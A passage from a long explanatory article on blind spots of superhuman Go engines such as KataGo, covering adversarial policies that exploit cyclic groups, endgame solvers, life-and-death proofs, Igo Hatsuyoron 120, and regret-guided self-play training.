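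These results rule out convolution as the sole cause. They fit the other half of Wu's account, that dangerous loops rarely arise in self-play, since the transformer's training included no special cyclic positions. The network's design may still matter. A convolutional network trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, and Tseng and colleagues cite a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable. A much deeper transformer might also do better.

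### The gift position

One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries found a mistake that doesn't involve loops. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. The diagram shows a simplified version of the position at the bottom edge of the board, with KataGo playing White.

```
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  X  X  X  O  O  .
1  .  X  .  O  .  O  .
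   A  B  C  D  E  F  G
```

White can safely connect the stone on D1 by playing E1. The mistake is to play C1. The two white stones on C1 and D1 then have only one liberty, and Black captures both by playing E1. Black's new stone on E1 also has only one liberty, at D1, so White would like to capture it by playing there. Players call this exchange "sending two, returning one".

But White isn't allowed to play D1. That capture would leave a white stone on D1 and empty points at C1 and E1, exactly as in the diagram. These games used positional superko, a version of the ko rule under which a repeated board is illegal whoever is to move. (A milder version, situational superko, forbids it only if the same player would be to move. It would allow the capture, because White was to move the first time and Black would be to move the second.)

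White therefore has to play somewhere else, and Black connects at D1. C1 is now an eye for Black. If Black's group has another eye, it lives, although White could have denied it the eye at C1 by connecting. In the adversary's games, the gift brings a dead group back to life and KataGo loses its lead.

It is hard to explain why KataGo plays such a move. The network trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the points where those rules forbid a move. Even if White could recapture, the gift would gain nothing, since recapturing would only restore the original position with Black to move. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* calls the behaviour inexplicable, and these studies offer no explanation as well supported as the one for cyclic groups.

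KataGo needs much less search to avoid this mistake. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the trick against the network without search, but failed repeatedly when it had 256 and 512 visits.

This is because Black's group comes to life only a few moves after the gift, and the number of moves is always about the same. To blunder, KataGo must search the area enough to rate C1 as worth playing, but not enough to find the moves that follow. That range is narrow and shrinks as the number of visits grows. With a cyclic group, the opponent can put many moves between the mistake and the capture, and the trap works better the less KataGo searches that part of the board.

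The gift position also shows that an adversary's win rate can be a misleading measure of which networks make a mistake. When Wu gave positions from the adversary's games to older KataGo networks, they misjudged them too, so the fault was not new. Yet the adversary never beat the June 2022 network, even at four visits, probably because it had become so specialised that it could set up the position only against the network it had trained on.

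Wu added gift positions and the new cyclic positions to KataGo's training in February 2024. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network.

### The flying dagger returns

KataGo was already training from chosen positions before anyone discovered its trouble with cyclic groups. About 14% of its self-play games start from unusual positions of many kinds, including variations of the Flying Dagger opening. Training on those variations fixed its early trouble with that opening.

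Tseng and colleagues did not have that collection of positions when they trained their transformer. They later paid Ryan Li, a 4 dan professional, to play two games against it. In the first, Li chose the Flying Dagger, and the transformer misplayed it and never recovered from the early disadvantage. They asked Li to avoid the opening in the second game, and the transformer won.

This is only one loss, and the transformer had a different design from KataGo and far less training. But early KataGo networks had the same weakness before the extra positions were added to their training, so the weakness most likely returned because the transformer was not trained on those positions. The case also suggests that self-play had not removed the problem by the time a network reached professional strength.

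### KataGo since 2024

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. KataGo was then introducing a larger kind of network, which their modified software could not run without extra work. In March 2026, KataGo's site announced a strong network of that larger size, which a contributor had trained mostly on KataGo's public data. An even larger network followed in April and now also generates games for further training. KataGo's version 1.16.5, from May 2026, mainly fixes bugs.

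The site's updates contain no information about cyclic groups and no win rates against any of the adversaries. The public training data presumably includes the games that started from cyclic positions, so the newer networks have probably learned to handle the rings and gifts that Wu added. They are much less certain to recognise a new kind of ring. Their greater strength is not a good reason to expect it, because when Tseng and colleagues trained networks without cyclic positions, the networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger.

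## Go problems checked against exact or long-studied solutions

KataGo's mistakes with cyclic groups are easy to confirm because the group is captured soon afterwards. Most mistakes in Go have no such obvious consequence. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that perfect play would always give the same result. Both Black and White win games when KataGo plays itself, so it clearly makes mistakes, but it is difficult to find the move that changed the result.

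An exact solver can sometimes find the correct answer to a Go problem, but Go has no counterpart to the chess endgame tables, because a Go board fills up during the game while captures empty a chessboard. Solvers can work out whole games only on tiny boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) counts 4 by 7 and 5 by 6 boards as large. Solvers can have bugs, so that study checked its solver against a brute-force search on 7,538 positions from even smaller boards and found no disagreements. On a full-size board, a solver can give exact answers only if the position is mostly settled or the question is about a single group.

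### Endgames that split into regions

Late in a game, safe stones often divide the remaining open points into separate regions. A move in one region doesn't affect the others, so a solver can analyse each region alone and then work out where to play first. If a board had 29 regions with three possible states each, the whole board would have 3²⁹ (about 70 trillion) possible states, but the solver would have to analyse only 87 local ones.

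The diagram shows two regions on part of a larger board, with X for black stones and O for white. All the stones are safe, and White is to move.

```
7  X  X  X  X  X  O
6  X  .  .  .  O  O
5  X  X  X  X  X  O
4  X  X  .  .  O  O
3  X  X  X  X  X  O
   C  D  E  F  G  H
```

Each region is a corridor that Black can close and White can enter. White should enter the longer one at F6. Black can then close either corridor to keep one point, and White enters the other and reduces it to nothing. If White enters the shorter one at F4 instead, Black closes the longer one at F6 and keeps two points. White therefore loses the game by playing F4 if the rest of the board is such that F6 would win by half a point.

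If a neutral point counts as zero, the solver can write the two corridors as

$$\{1 \mid 0\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{2 \mid \{1 \mid 0\}\}$$

with the result of Black's move on the left of each bar and the result of White's on the right. Go players often value such a region at the average of the two results. The short corridor is then worth 1/2 and the long one 5/4, so a move gains 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second. In a corridor of n points, a move gains

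$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Moves in corridors of six and seven points differ in value by only 1/64 of a point. But final scores are whole numbers before komi, so choosing the wrong corridor can still lose a full point.

The solver used to test KataGo applies the same idea with exact values in place of averages. It identifies the safe stones and territory, separates the remaining regions, and searches every sequence of moves within each one. This includes sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, since the other may have played elsewhere. The solver then compares how much each move improves its region, called the move's incentive. If one incentive is greater than all the others, a move with that incentive is optimal. Otherwise, the solver searches the leading candidates for the one that gives the best final score.

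### KataGo against the solver

In the master's thesis *Analyzing KataGo*, Husna (2024) used this solver to label endgame positions with every winning move. Husna and Müller (2025) followed with a shorter version, *Analysing KataGo*. They started with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. People had verified that the regions in the book's problems were independent, and Müller had earlier modified the problems so that a program could verify this too, without changing the value of any region.

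Husna and Müller got 126 more positions from perfect games by having the solver play out nine of the modified problems. Another 371 came from versions of problem C.11 in which most of its 29 regions had become settled territory.

The tests used a strong KataGo network with 18 blocks and a weak one with six. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a suboptimal move, averaged over five runs.

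| Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 60.0 | 41.8 | 56.4 | 26.4 |
| Modified problems (22) | 64.5 | 38.2 | 59.1 | 22.7 |
| Perfect games (126) | 21.6 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| Parts of C.11 (371) | 4.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The lower error rates in the last two rows don't show that KataGo had mastered this kind of endgame. Most of the original problems have only one or two winning moves, while many of the added positions have four to ten. The positions also get simpler as a perfect game nears its end.

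Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily, but it still solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With only 22 problems in each set, one problem changes the solve rate by 4.5 percentage points, and KataGo's choices varied between runs, so the decline may be partly chance. But the strong network clearly didn't show the steady improvement that Fluri and colleagues measured in Leela's consistency.

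KataGo also played whole endgames as White against the solver, starting at 120 of the positions from perfect games. It won 109 and lost 11, although White could have won all 120. The thesis reports that KataGo used 100 visits per move in these matches, while the paper reports 500. The losses may come from fewer than 11 separate weaknesses, since many of the starting positions lie along the same few lines of play.

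### A puzzle that search does not solve

In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. The strong network's policy gives K1 a probability of 10%, and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. A 10% prior is high enough for the search to try K1 early.

KataGo searches the winning move, K1, but does not evaluate it as a win. Its evaluation of K1 rises for a while and then falls. After 25,600 visits, nearly all the search goes to F11, a losing move, despite its low prior. With more than 200,000 visits, KataGo still does not choose K1, and it estimates White's winning chances at 30% to 34% when the true figure is 100%.

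In the modified version of C.11, KataGo makes the opposite error, giving even the losing moves a high chance of winning. It starts choosing P9, one of the four winning moves, after 1,600 visits, but with more search it switches to C5, which loses. Husna and Müller conclude that it cannot distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones. If so, its earlier choice of P9 was partly luck.

They found that KataGo has particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, and often prefers a capture worth slightly less. In one modified problem, only D7 wins, but the strong network without search prefers E1, a move of nearly the same value.

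Few amateurs would solve these problems either. According to Husna, Berlekamp set up a plausible endgame position and beat a Japanese champion from it, then exchanged colours and won again. The solver proves that KataGo errs, but C.3 is not a position that looks easy to a person and hard to a machine. The clearest example of that kind has only three unsettled points, and the error came from the weak network playing without search.

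Search was more useful when the same research group tested Leela Chess Zero on chess endings with three to five pieces, removing most of the mistakes, though some took a long time to correct. In one position from Haque and colleagues, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela needed about 12,000 visits to stop preferring the drawing move.

### Proving that a group lives

The goal of a life-and-death problem is to determine whether a player can save a particular group of stones. Most of the rest of the board doesn't affect the answer, though it may be far too complicated to solve. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a solver that automatically identifies which points matter.

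Suppose White has to save the group and Black moves first. The solver tries a Black move far away and finds a White reply that makes the group safe even if Black then plays any number of times in a row. The solver marks the points this safety depends on, called the relevance zone. White's reply would have worked against any Black move outside the zone, so the solver can rule out all those moves at once.

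The solver then tries Black's moves inside the zone. White needs an answer to each one, and each answer has its own zone, which the solver adds to the first. The proof is complete when White has an answer to every Black move in the combined zone. The zone may be larger than necessary, which slows the search but doesn't invalidate the proof. In earlier work, people had to mark the area by hand, and an area that was too small could give a wrong answer.

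Shih and colleagues tested a solver on 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary*, all on the 19 by 19 board. An older method had solved 11 of them. With relevance zones and a network trained to make groups live quickly, the solver proved 68 within five minutes each. A version that stored and reused the patterns inside its zones proved 83. An amateur 6 dan player then chose seven of the 83 for closer study, looking for large zones, unusual patterns and answers that differed from the book's.

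The solver's answer differed from the book's in two of the seven problems. In one, the book rejects a move that saves the group because it leaves less territory. In the other, the book gives only one correct first move, but the solver proved that another also saves the group. A test based only on the book would have marked that other move as a mistake.

The proofs also exposed errors by the solver's own neural network, as opposed to KataGo's. This is a small five-block network built on CGI, one of the four programs that Lan and colleagues attacked. In one problem, Black can live by letting White capture several stones and then capturing in the space they leave. While the solver was working on this problem, the network gave White 0.99, close to a certain win, in a position where Black lives. In another problem, which White solves by sacrificing three stones, the network gave Black 0.99 after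 the correct first move, and the search gradually lowered this to −0.95.

Search therefore corrected these misjudgments. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in training, which would fit what happened with fortresses and cyclic groups. But their network was far smaller than KataGo's, and they did not run KataGo on the problems, so the study does not show whether KataGo would make the same errors. Experienced players also find some of the patterns difficult.

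### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

Some problems are too large for any solver, but people have studied them for so long that human analysis can serve as a check on an engine. The best-known is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled in 1713 for the school's best students. The public didn't know about the problem until an old copy of the book turned up in 1982. The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, run by the German amateur Thomas Redecker, describes the problem as widely believed to be the hardest ever composed in Go.

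The problem starts with the board partly full and Black to move. The solution contains an unusual seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other's stones. A chain of black stones then extends from this seki across the centre of the board, and large groups elsewhere race to capture each other. A single move can decide the race, and some early choices have effects about 100 moves later.

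According to Jane Street, engines trained by ordinary self-play almost completely failed to understand the problem. They missed key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and the races required precise judgement. Typical mistakes were blocking Black's chain too early as White and playing elsewhere as Black when the fight needed a move.

In 2019, Wu and Redecker had KataGo train on the problem for a week. About 70% of its self-play games began from the problem or its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. About a sixth of the problem games began from the original position, and the others began from later positions, many of them taken from Redecker's analysis without its answers. Wu set komi near KataGo's estimate of the fair value at the time, so that a single point could decide a game.

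KataGo soon stopped making the typical mistakes, but other errors lasted for days. In the forum thread started by Cassandra (2019), in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Wu describes a period when KataGo overrated one of Black's plans. As White, it then avoided the main fight altogether and accepted an ordinary game that it often lost by five to ten points. Later it found the moves that refute Black's plan. Only in about the last two days did it strongly favour the guzumi, an ugly-looking move that Redecker had discovered. (Cassandra is Redecker's username.)

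KataGo also found three moves that the analysts had missed. One of them, move 94, threatens to capture a single black stone and works only at that point in the sequence. By Redecker's count, it reduced Black's winning margin from three points to one. With all three moves, KataGo predicted that White would win by two points, or at least by one. The margin was uncertain partly because KataGo did not yet support Japanese scoring.

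After the training, the engine that had misread the problem could correct mistakes in the human analysis. Wu still found lines where KataGo was badly overconfident or underconfident, and others where it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

### Mistakes that people still found

At the end of June 2021, Redecker examined a series of games in which a specially trained KataGo network played the problem Igo Hatsuyôron 120 against itself. KataGo made mistakes in about half of them, according to *Variations of Our Solution (Ib)* (2021). The games used different amounts of search, and more search did not reliably mean fewer mistakes. The page gives no error rate for each amount, so it doesn't show whether more search helped on average.

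Finding the mistakes was hard work. Redecker admits that wishful thinking led to several false alarms, and kept them on the website to show how easy it is to err. Decades of human study are a useful check on an engine, but the people doing the checking had already missed three important moves.

A forum user called Friday9i trained another version of KataGo for 11 months. Redecker looked for positions that it got wrong, and Friday9i added them to the training until KataGo could handle them. Redecker then found new weaknesses, and they repeated the process.

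The result, announced in February 2022, is a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one or two points, depending on whether White captured a stone before the problem begins. KataGo found this line after less than four months of training, and seven more months did not change it. The website calls the problem "potentially" solved and warns that everyone may have overlooked a crucial move.

This doesn't prove that White wins, because a proof would need an answer to every Black move at every turn, as the relevance-zone proofs have. Training explores only the moves that the network or its trainers select, so an unexplored strong move could still change the result. The problem also doesn't split into independent regions, because a move in one corner can change a race on the other side of the board.

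Later work has made the result more credible. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), Redecker and Friday9i trained their networks in very different ways, and both arrived at a two-point win for White when White starts with one captured stone. But both networks are versions of KataGo, and Redecker used games between them to find his own network's errors, so the two results are not fully independent. In 2026 he was still testing other lines that seem to lead to the same score.

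### A lost point, a lost group and a lost game

In the endgame puzzles, White can win by at most half a point, so losing one point means losing the game. Elsewhere, the same error may not change the winner. In one match that began from part of C.11, KataGo had the losing side and played F16, which made it lose by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

KataGo often plays winning moves that are not the largest available. In 345 positions from C.11 where one incentive was clearly best, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a winning move but chose one with the best incentive only 74% of the time. An engine trained mainly to win gains little from finding the largest move, but its choices could mislead someone who uses it to learn exact endgame play.

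Losing a group usually means losing far more points, but a proof that a group can live doesn't show that saving it is the best move on the board, or which way of saving it is best. In the problem where the book's and the solver's answers differed on territory, both moves save the group, but in a close game perhaps only one would win.

In Igo Hatsuyoron 120, one badly timed capture by Black lets a large white group live, and White then owns the whole right half of the board. Black loses only one point by playing the guzumi too early, but the website also calls this a grave mistake because the analysts are looking for the exact score.

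Measures based on winning chances, such as the one Lan and colleagues used, don't show these differences. A one-point error in a game decided by half a point can turn a certain win into a certain loss, and so can the loss of a huge group. A person can see the group being captured but may need a solver to confirm the one-point loss.

### How close these problems are to ordinary play

The endgame puzzles are realistic in that they split into separate regions, as real games often do near the end. They are unusual in having so many regions of nearly equal value and so few winning moves. By the time a real game reaches this stage, one player is often so far ahead that a one-point error doesn't change who wins. KataGo's 26% error rate on the original problems is therefore a poor estimate of how often it loses real games that it was winning.

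Husna considers these puzzles more practical than Lan and colleagues' positions, which were made by adding meaningless stones. The puzzles' shapes may look more natural, but the altered positions are closer to recorded games and usually contain more obvious mistakes. The endgame puzzles have the stronger proof.

Problems from a life-and-death book resemble corner fights in real games, though the seven that Shih and colleagues analysed were chosen partly for their rare patterns. Igo Hatsuyoron 120 is the least typical problem, since Wu doubted that anything like its shapes would occur in a normal game. KataGo learned to handle this one position by training on it, much as AlphaZero did with the Penrose positions. Wu left open whether a more general method could remove the weaknesses that the problem exposed.

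## Positions selected by the engine's own errors during training

People chose KataGo's training positions for Igo Hatsuyoron 120 and for cyclic groups, as well as AlphaZero's puzzles, so somebody had to find each weakness before training could repair it. An engine could find some of its own weaknesses, because every self-play game records the engine's predictions and what then happened. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to choose where new training games start. The method was designed to produce stronger play from less training, but it also builds up a list of positions that the engine handles badly.

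### Go-Exploit and its archive

An earlier method picks starting positions regardless of whether the engine misplays them. AlphaZero normally starts every training game from the opening position and varies its moves most in the first few turns. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) argue that AlphaZero therefore explores later positions too little. Their program, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or their search trees. In the best settings they found, it starts at least 90% of its training games from a random position in the archive.

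Go-Exploit's restarted games are shorter than AlphaZero's, so its network trains on more results. In Go on a 9 by 9 board, AlphaZero finished about 75 games per training step and Go-Exploit at least 147. More results help because all the positions in a game share one result, and a single late blunder can make it misleading for all of them. Four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 75% and 80% against AlphaZero a third of the way through training, and between 64% and 67% at the end.

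KataGo also varies its starting positions, by playing the first few moves directly from the policy output and sometimes branching from an earlier game. When Trudeau and Bowling added this scheme to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it helped much less than Go-Exploit.

Go-Exploit draws each archive entry with equal probability, but a position can have several entries, so it draws common positions more often. This is the wrong bias for finding blunders, because the engine has usually learned the common positions already. Trudeau and Bowling left other ways of weighting the archive to future work.

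### How to calculate regret

Tsai and colleagues weight positions by regret, the average squared gap between the engine's estimates and the final result. For a game with positions s₀ to s_T and result z, the regret of position s_t is

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V_{\text{selected}}(s_i) - z\bigr)^2$$

where V_selected(s_i) is the value that search gives to the move it chose at s_i. The engine chooses no move in the final position, which leaves T − t gaps to average.

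Suppose White loses a game, so z is −1 from White's point of view. The table shows invented estimates for the last five moves.

| Moves left | Estimate for White | Squared gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Regret is highest with four moves left, where the engine started to overrate White. An engine that rated every position as even would have a regret of 1 throughout, so only a regret above 1 shows that the engine favoured the eventual loser at some point.

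Even a high regret shows only that something unexpected happened at or after the position, not that the engine misjudged it. White may really have been winning with four moves left and then made a losing move, perhaps one of the random moves that training includes. Determining what happened requires an examiner or a solver.

### From ranking to new games

Regret can be calculated only for positions that occurred in a finished game. Search trees contain many more positions, so Tsai and colleagues train the network to recognise promising ones. Predicting regret directly is difficult because it is close to zero nearly everywhere, and where it is high it tends to fall once the engine has practised. They therefore add an output that only has to put positions in the right order. It gives each position s a score γ_s, which they convert into a share ρ(s), and training reduces the loss L:

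$$\rho(s) = \frac{e^{\gamma_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\gamma_{s'}}}, \qquad L = -\log \sum_{s} \rho(s)\,e^{R(s)}$$

The loss falls as positions with high regret get a larger share. For example, if two positions have regrets of 0 and 2, equal shares give a loss of about −1.43, and giving 90% to the position with regret 2 lowers it to −1.91.

The program then works as follows:

1. It starts half its games from the empty board and half from a stored position.
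2. After a game from the empty board, it takes the position with the highest score among all those in the game and its search trees.
3. It calculates that position's regret if the position occurred in the game. If the position occurred only in a search tree, another output of the network estimates the regret.
4. It stores the position. The store holds 100 positions, and once it is full, a new position has to beat the lowest regret there and takes that position's place.
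5. After a game from a stored position, it updates the position's regret.

The update mixes the old regret with the regret from the new game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{game}}$$

with α set to 0.5. Say the program has stored the position from the table with a regret of 1.365, and the next game from there gives 0.40. The new figure is 0.5 × 1.365 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 0.88.

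This has a large effect on how often the position comes up again, because the program draws stored positions with probability

$$P(s_i) = \frac{R(s_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j R(s_j)^{1/\tau}}$$

and τ is 0.1, which raises each regret to the tenth power. The position's weight in the draw falls from about 22 to 0.29, nearly 80-fold. One good game is almost enough to retire it if other stored positions still have a regret above 1.

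### Gains in playing strength

Tsai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary AlphaZero and with Go-Exploit in 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each method used small three-block networks and 200 visits per move, and trained on 48 million positions in Go and 36 million in each of the other games. The table gives the new method's lead in Elo points, then each method's win rate against outside programs, which in Go were small KataGo networks.

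| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's win rate | Go-Exploit's win rate | New method's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The average lead over AlphaZero is 77 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61%. Each figure averages only two training runs. With these small networks, the new method took about a quarter longer per round of training, so its lead would be smaller for equal computing time. With 15-block networks, it took only about 3% longer.

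Go-Exploit had a lower Elo rating than AlphaZero in Go and Hex, but it did better than AlphaZero against the outside programs in all three games. The Elo ratings come from games against an earlier AlphaZero network, so the choice of opponent evidently affects how the methods compare. The regret method came out ahead on both measures.

Tsai and colleagues think that random selection stops working late in training because the engine has already mastered most of the archive. They have some evidence for this. The average regret of 2,000 randomly chosen positions fell during training, especially in Hex, while the average for positions the ranking output picked stayed much higher.

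A test on a stronger engine is more relevant to superhuman play. It started with a 15-block network for 9 by 9 Go that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After 40 more rounds of training with each method, its win rate was 70.2% with AlphaZero, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with the regret method. Strong engines seem to make mistakes in their own games that ordinary training is slow to fix.

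### A seki in 9 by 9 Go

One position that the program often selected is from 9 by 9 Go. According to Tsai and colleagues, White can win only by playing H9, on the top edge, to create a seki that keeps some stones alive near the top right corner.

The engine played from this position against an AlphaZero baseline at different stages of training, and its win rate rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. From a similar position, in which H9 is again the only winning move, its win rate rose from 47% to 85%.

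If White's win is as clear as Tsai and colleagues describe, the engine had been failing to win more than half of its games from a won position. Its improvement in the similar position suggests that it learned something about the seki rather than just memorising one board. AlphaZero did much worse when Zahavy and colleagues held back the whole Penrose family from its training. But Tsai and colleagues' evidence comes from one related position with the same winning move on the same point, and they do not report whether the program had stored that position too. They also did not test people on either position, so it is unclear how many amateurs would find H9.

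These win rates are better evidence of learning than the fall in regret. In Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered to 0.296 just before they left. Some of that fall would happen without any learning. A position enters the store partly because a game from it went unusually badly, so the next game is likely to go better. It leaves only when its regret is the lowest in the store.

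### Errors that both sides share

The regret formula measures the difference between the engine's estimates and the result of a game it plays against itself. In their conference slides, Tsai and colleagues describe regret as approximating the distance between the engine's play and perfect play, but the estimates and the result can both be wrong in the same way.

Suppose White could capture a ring of Black's stones, but the engine estimates the position at 0.95 for Black whichever side it is playing. As White, it doesn't try to surround the ring, so Black wins, and each position adds a squared gap of (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, to the regret. If White had found the capture, the same estimate would have added (0.95 + 1)², or about 3.8. The estimate is equally wrong in both games, but the error raises regret substantially only when the opponent exploits it.

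If White finds the capture in one game out of a hundred, the average contribution is about 0.04, far below the typical regret of a stored position. The one surprising game might not even get the position stored, because the ranking output selects the candidate position and has learned from all the other games, where such positions caused no surprise. Even if the position were stored with a regret of 3.8, that value would fall to 0.48 after three more games in which White missed the capture.

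Random moves, search noise and restarts from positions that the engine searched but never played all give it some chance of discovering its error. A game that happens to start a few moves before the capture may also reveal the error, since KataGo usually detects the danger by then. The engine might then work backwards to earlier positions, but a person or program must first produce the late position.

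KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups shows that a full-strength engine can have an error of this kind. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes Wu's observation that even where the network's faulty way of counting ought to fail, the group often happens to be alive. In those games the result matches the engine's evaluation even though the reasoning behind it is wrong, and regret stays low.

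Tsai and colleagues did not test whether their method finds shared errors, since they never compared the engine's evaluations with exact solutions. The higher win rate against KataGo shows that the engine plays better against an independent opponent, but not that it corrected errors that went undetected in self-play. KataGo also learned by self-play and may share some of the same mistakes.

The best available measurement comes from Connect Four, a much simpler game. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and checked 60 of its self-play games with a perfect solver. The player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%), because the opponent, a copy of the same engine, failed to convert a certain win. Training on those games would teach the network that the 117 positions were good for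 the player who should have lost.

This shows that self-play results can be wrong quite often, at least in an engine far from perfect play. Kong and colleagues counted results without comparing them with the engine's evaluations, so their count doesn't show how many of the errors regret would miss. If the engine had correctly rated a position as lost before the upset, the position's regret would have been high. Regret would have missed only the cases where the engine wrongly expected to win. Separating the two would only require also recording the engine's own estimate for each position.

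Kong and colleagues also tried giving the network the solver's best moves during training. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. After this training, the engine played 60 perfect games of Chomp on a 10 by 11 board. In Connect Four it chose the solver's moves more often, but the share of lost positions that it went on to win rose slightly, to 17.4%. Outside knowledge can therefore correct errors that stay hidden in self-play, but evidently not always.

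### Small boards and small networks

Most of the regret experiments used three-block networks, each trained for about 150 hours on one graphics processor. The stronger 15-block network took about 1,060 hours before the extra training began. KataGo's main networks have had 20 blocks or more and play on boards with over four times as many points as 9 by 9. Wu's original run, now far surpassed, used about 27 processors for 19 days, or some 12,300 processor-hours. The processors were different, so the comparison is rough.

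Tsai and colleagues expect their method to also work for 19 by 19 Go, where a related method has already helped. In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues replay games from positions where the result tends to change from one game to the next. They report efficiency gains of up to 58.5% on the 9 by 9 board and 47.3% on the 19 by 19 board.

That method has a similar weakness, because the result won't change if both sides overlook the same move every time. But it does make the engine play out the moves it nearly chose. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search changes the best move, the new choice is one of the top three runners-up 79% of the time. The method is less likely to uncover a move to which the policy output gives almost no probability, such as the kill at E1 in the altered AlphaGo Zero game.

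## What searching over positions shows that a trained opponent does not

Researchers can look for errors that self-play hides by searching for positions that the engine misplays or by training an opponent to beat it. These methods look for different things, so one can find a serious weakness even when the other finds none.

### A bad move and a lost game

A position search starts from a chosen set of positions, such as every position in a collection of games, with two stones added to each. It looks for any position where the engine's move loses much of the position's value, regardless of how the position arose.

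A trained adversary starts from the opening and gets a reward only for winning. An engine's error is useful to it only if it can reach the position and then exploit the mistake. Which positions it can reach depends on the engine as well as the rules, because the engine chooses half the moves. Two people might easily reach a position that never occurs against an engine that plays differently from them.

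Suppose an engine has three flaws, A, B and C. An opponent that aims for one of them can force the necessary position with probability 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. Assume that it always wins from there and otherwise loses. If it aims for A in a share q of its games and for B in the rest, its win rate is

$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6q$$

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the adversary to aim for A every time, and its games provide no information about B. If the developers repair A, further training leads the adversary to B. Once they have repaired B too, the adversary loses every game, even though C remains.

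In a real game the adversary might be able to try B after failing to get A. It would then win 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 93%, of its games. Learning B would add only 3 percentage points while A still works, so there would be little pressure to learn it.

A position search that covers all three flaws can list them together, but it doesn't show that A loses nine games in ten or that C never comes up in play. If the set of positions searched leaves out A, the search misses the most important flaw.

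### The dispute over the first adversary

Lan and colleagues found many positions that KataGo misplays but could not systematically steer it into them. They suggested training an adversary that exploits such positions, and called this an open problem. They also argued that an adversary another team trained after their paper came out did not really beat KataGo.

That adversary came before the one that used cyclic groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of their paper. The adversary took a small corner, scattered weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled, and waited for KataGo to pass. Then it passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win. It won 999 of 1,000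 games against KataGo's network without search and up to 54% of games against KataGo with 64 visits, but did badly at 128 visits or more.

Lan and colleagues objected that people would remove the dead stones before counting, so KataGo would win. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was set to play. It had trained on those rules, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more like a person.

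Passing was a mistake because it lost KataGo a won game under the rules in force. But the mistake doesn't show that KataGo misjudges which stones are alive, and someone playing the engine under ordinary human scoring would never notice the problem.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary, which learned to capture cyclic groups, a strategy that wins under any normal scoring. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing. This answers the objection about scoring but doesn't solve the problem that Lan and colleagues posed, because the new adversary learned without their positions and exploits a different weakness.

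Wang and colleagues also criticized the altered positions. They argued that the move history implies KataGo has just played a poor move, which makes the input very unusual, and that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a chosen move would have easier ways to win. The E1 example supports the first criticism, since KataGo's network found the right move once E3 was marked as the latest move. The second applies only to opponents. Club players do waste moves, and a person who loads one of their games into KataGo for analysis isn't forcing it to do anything.

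### One flaw at a time

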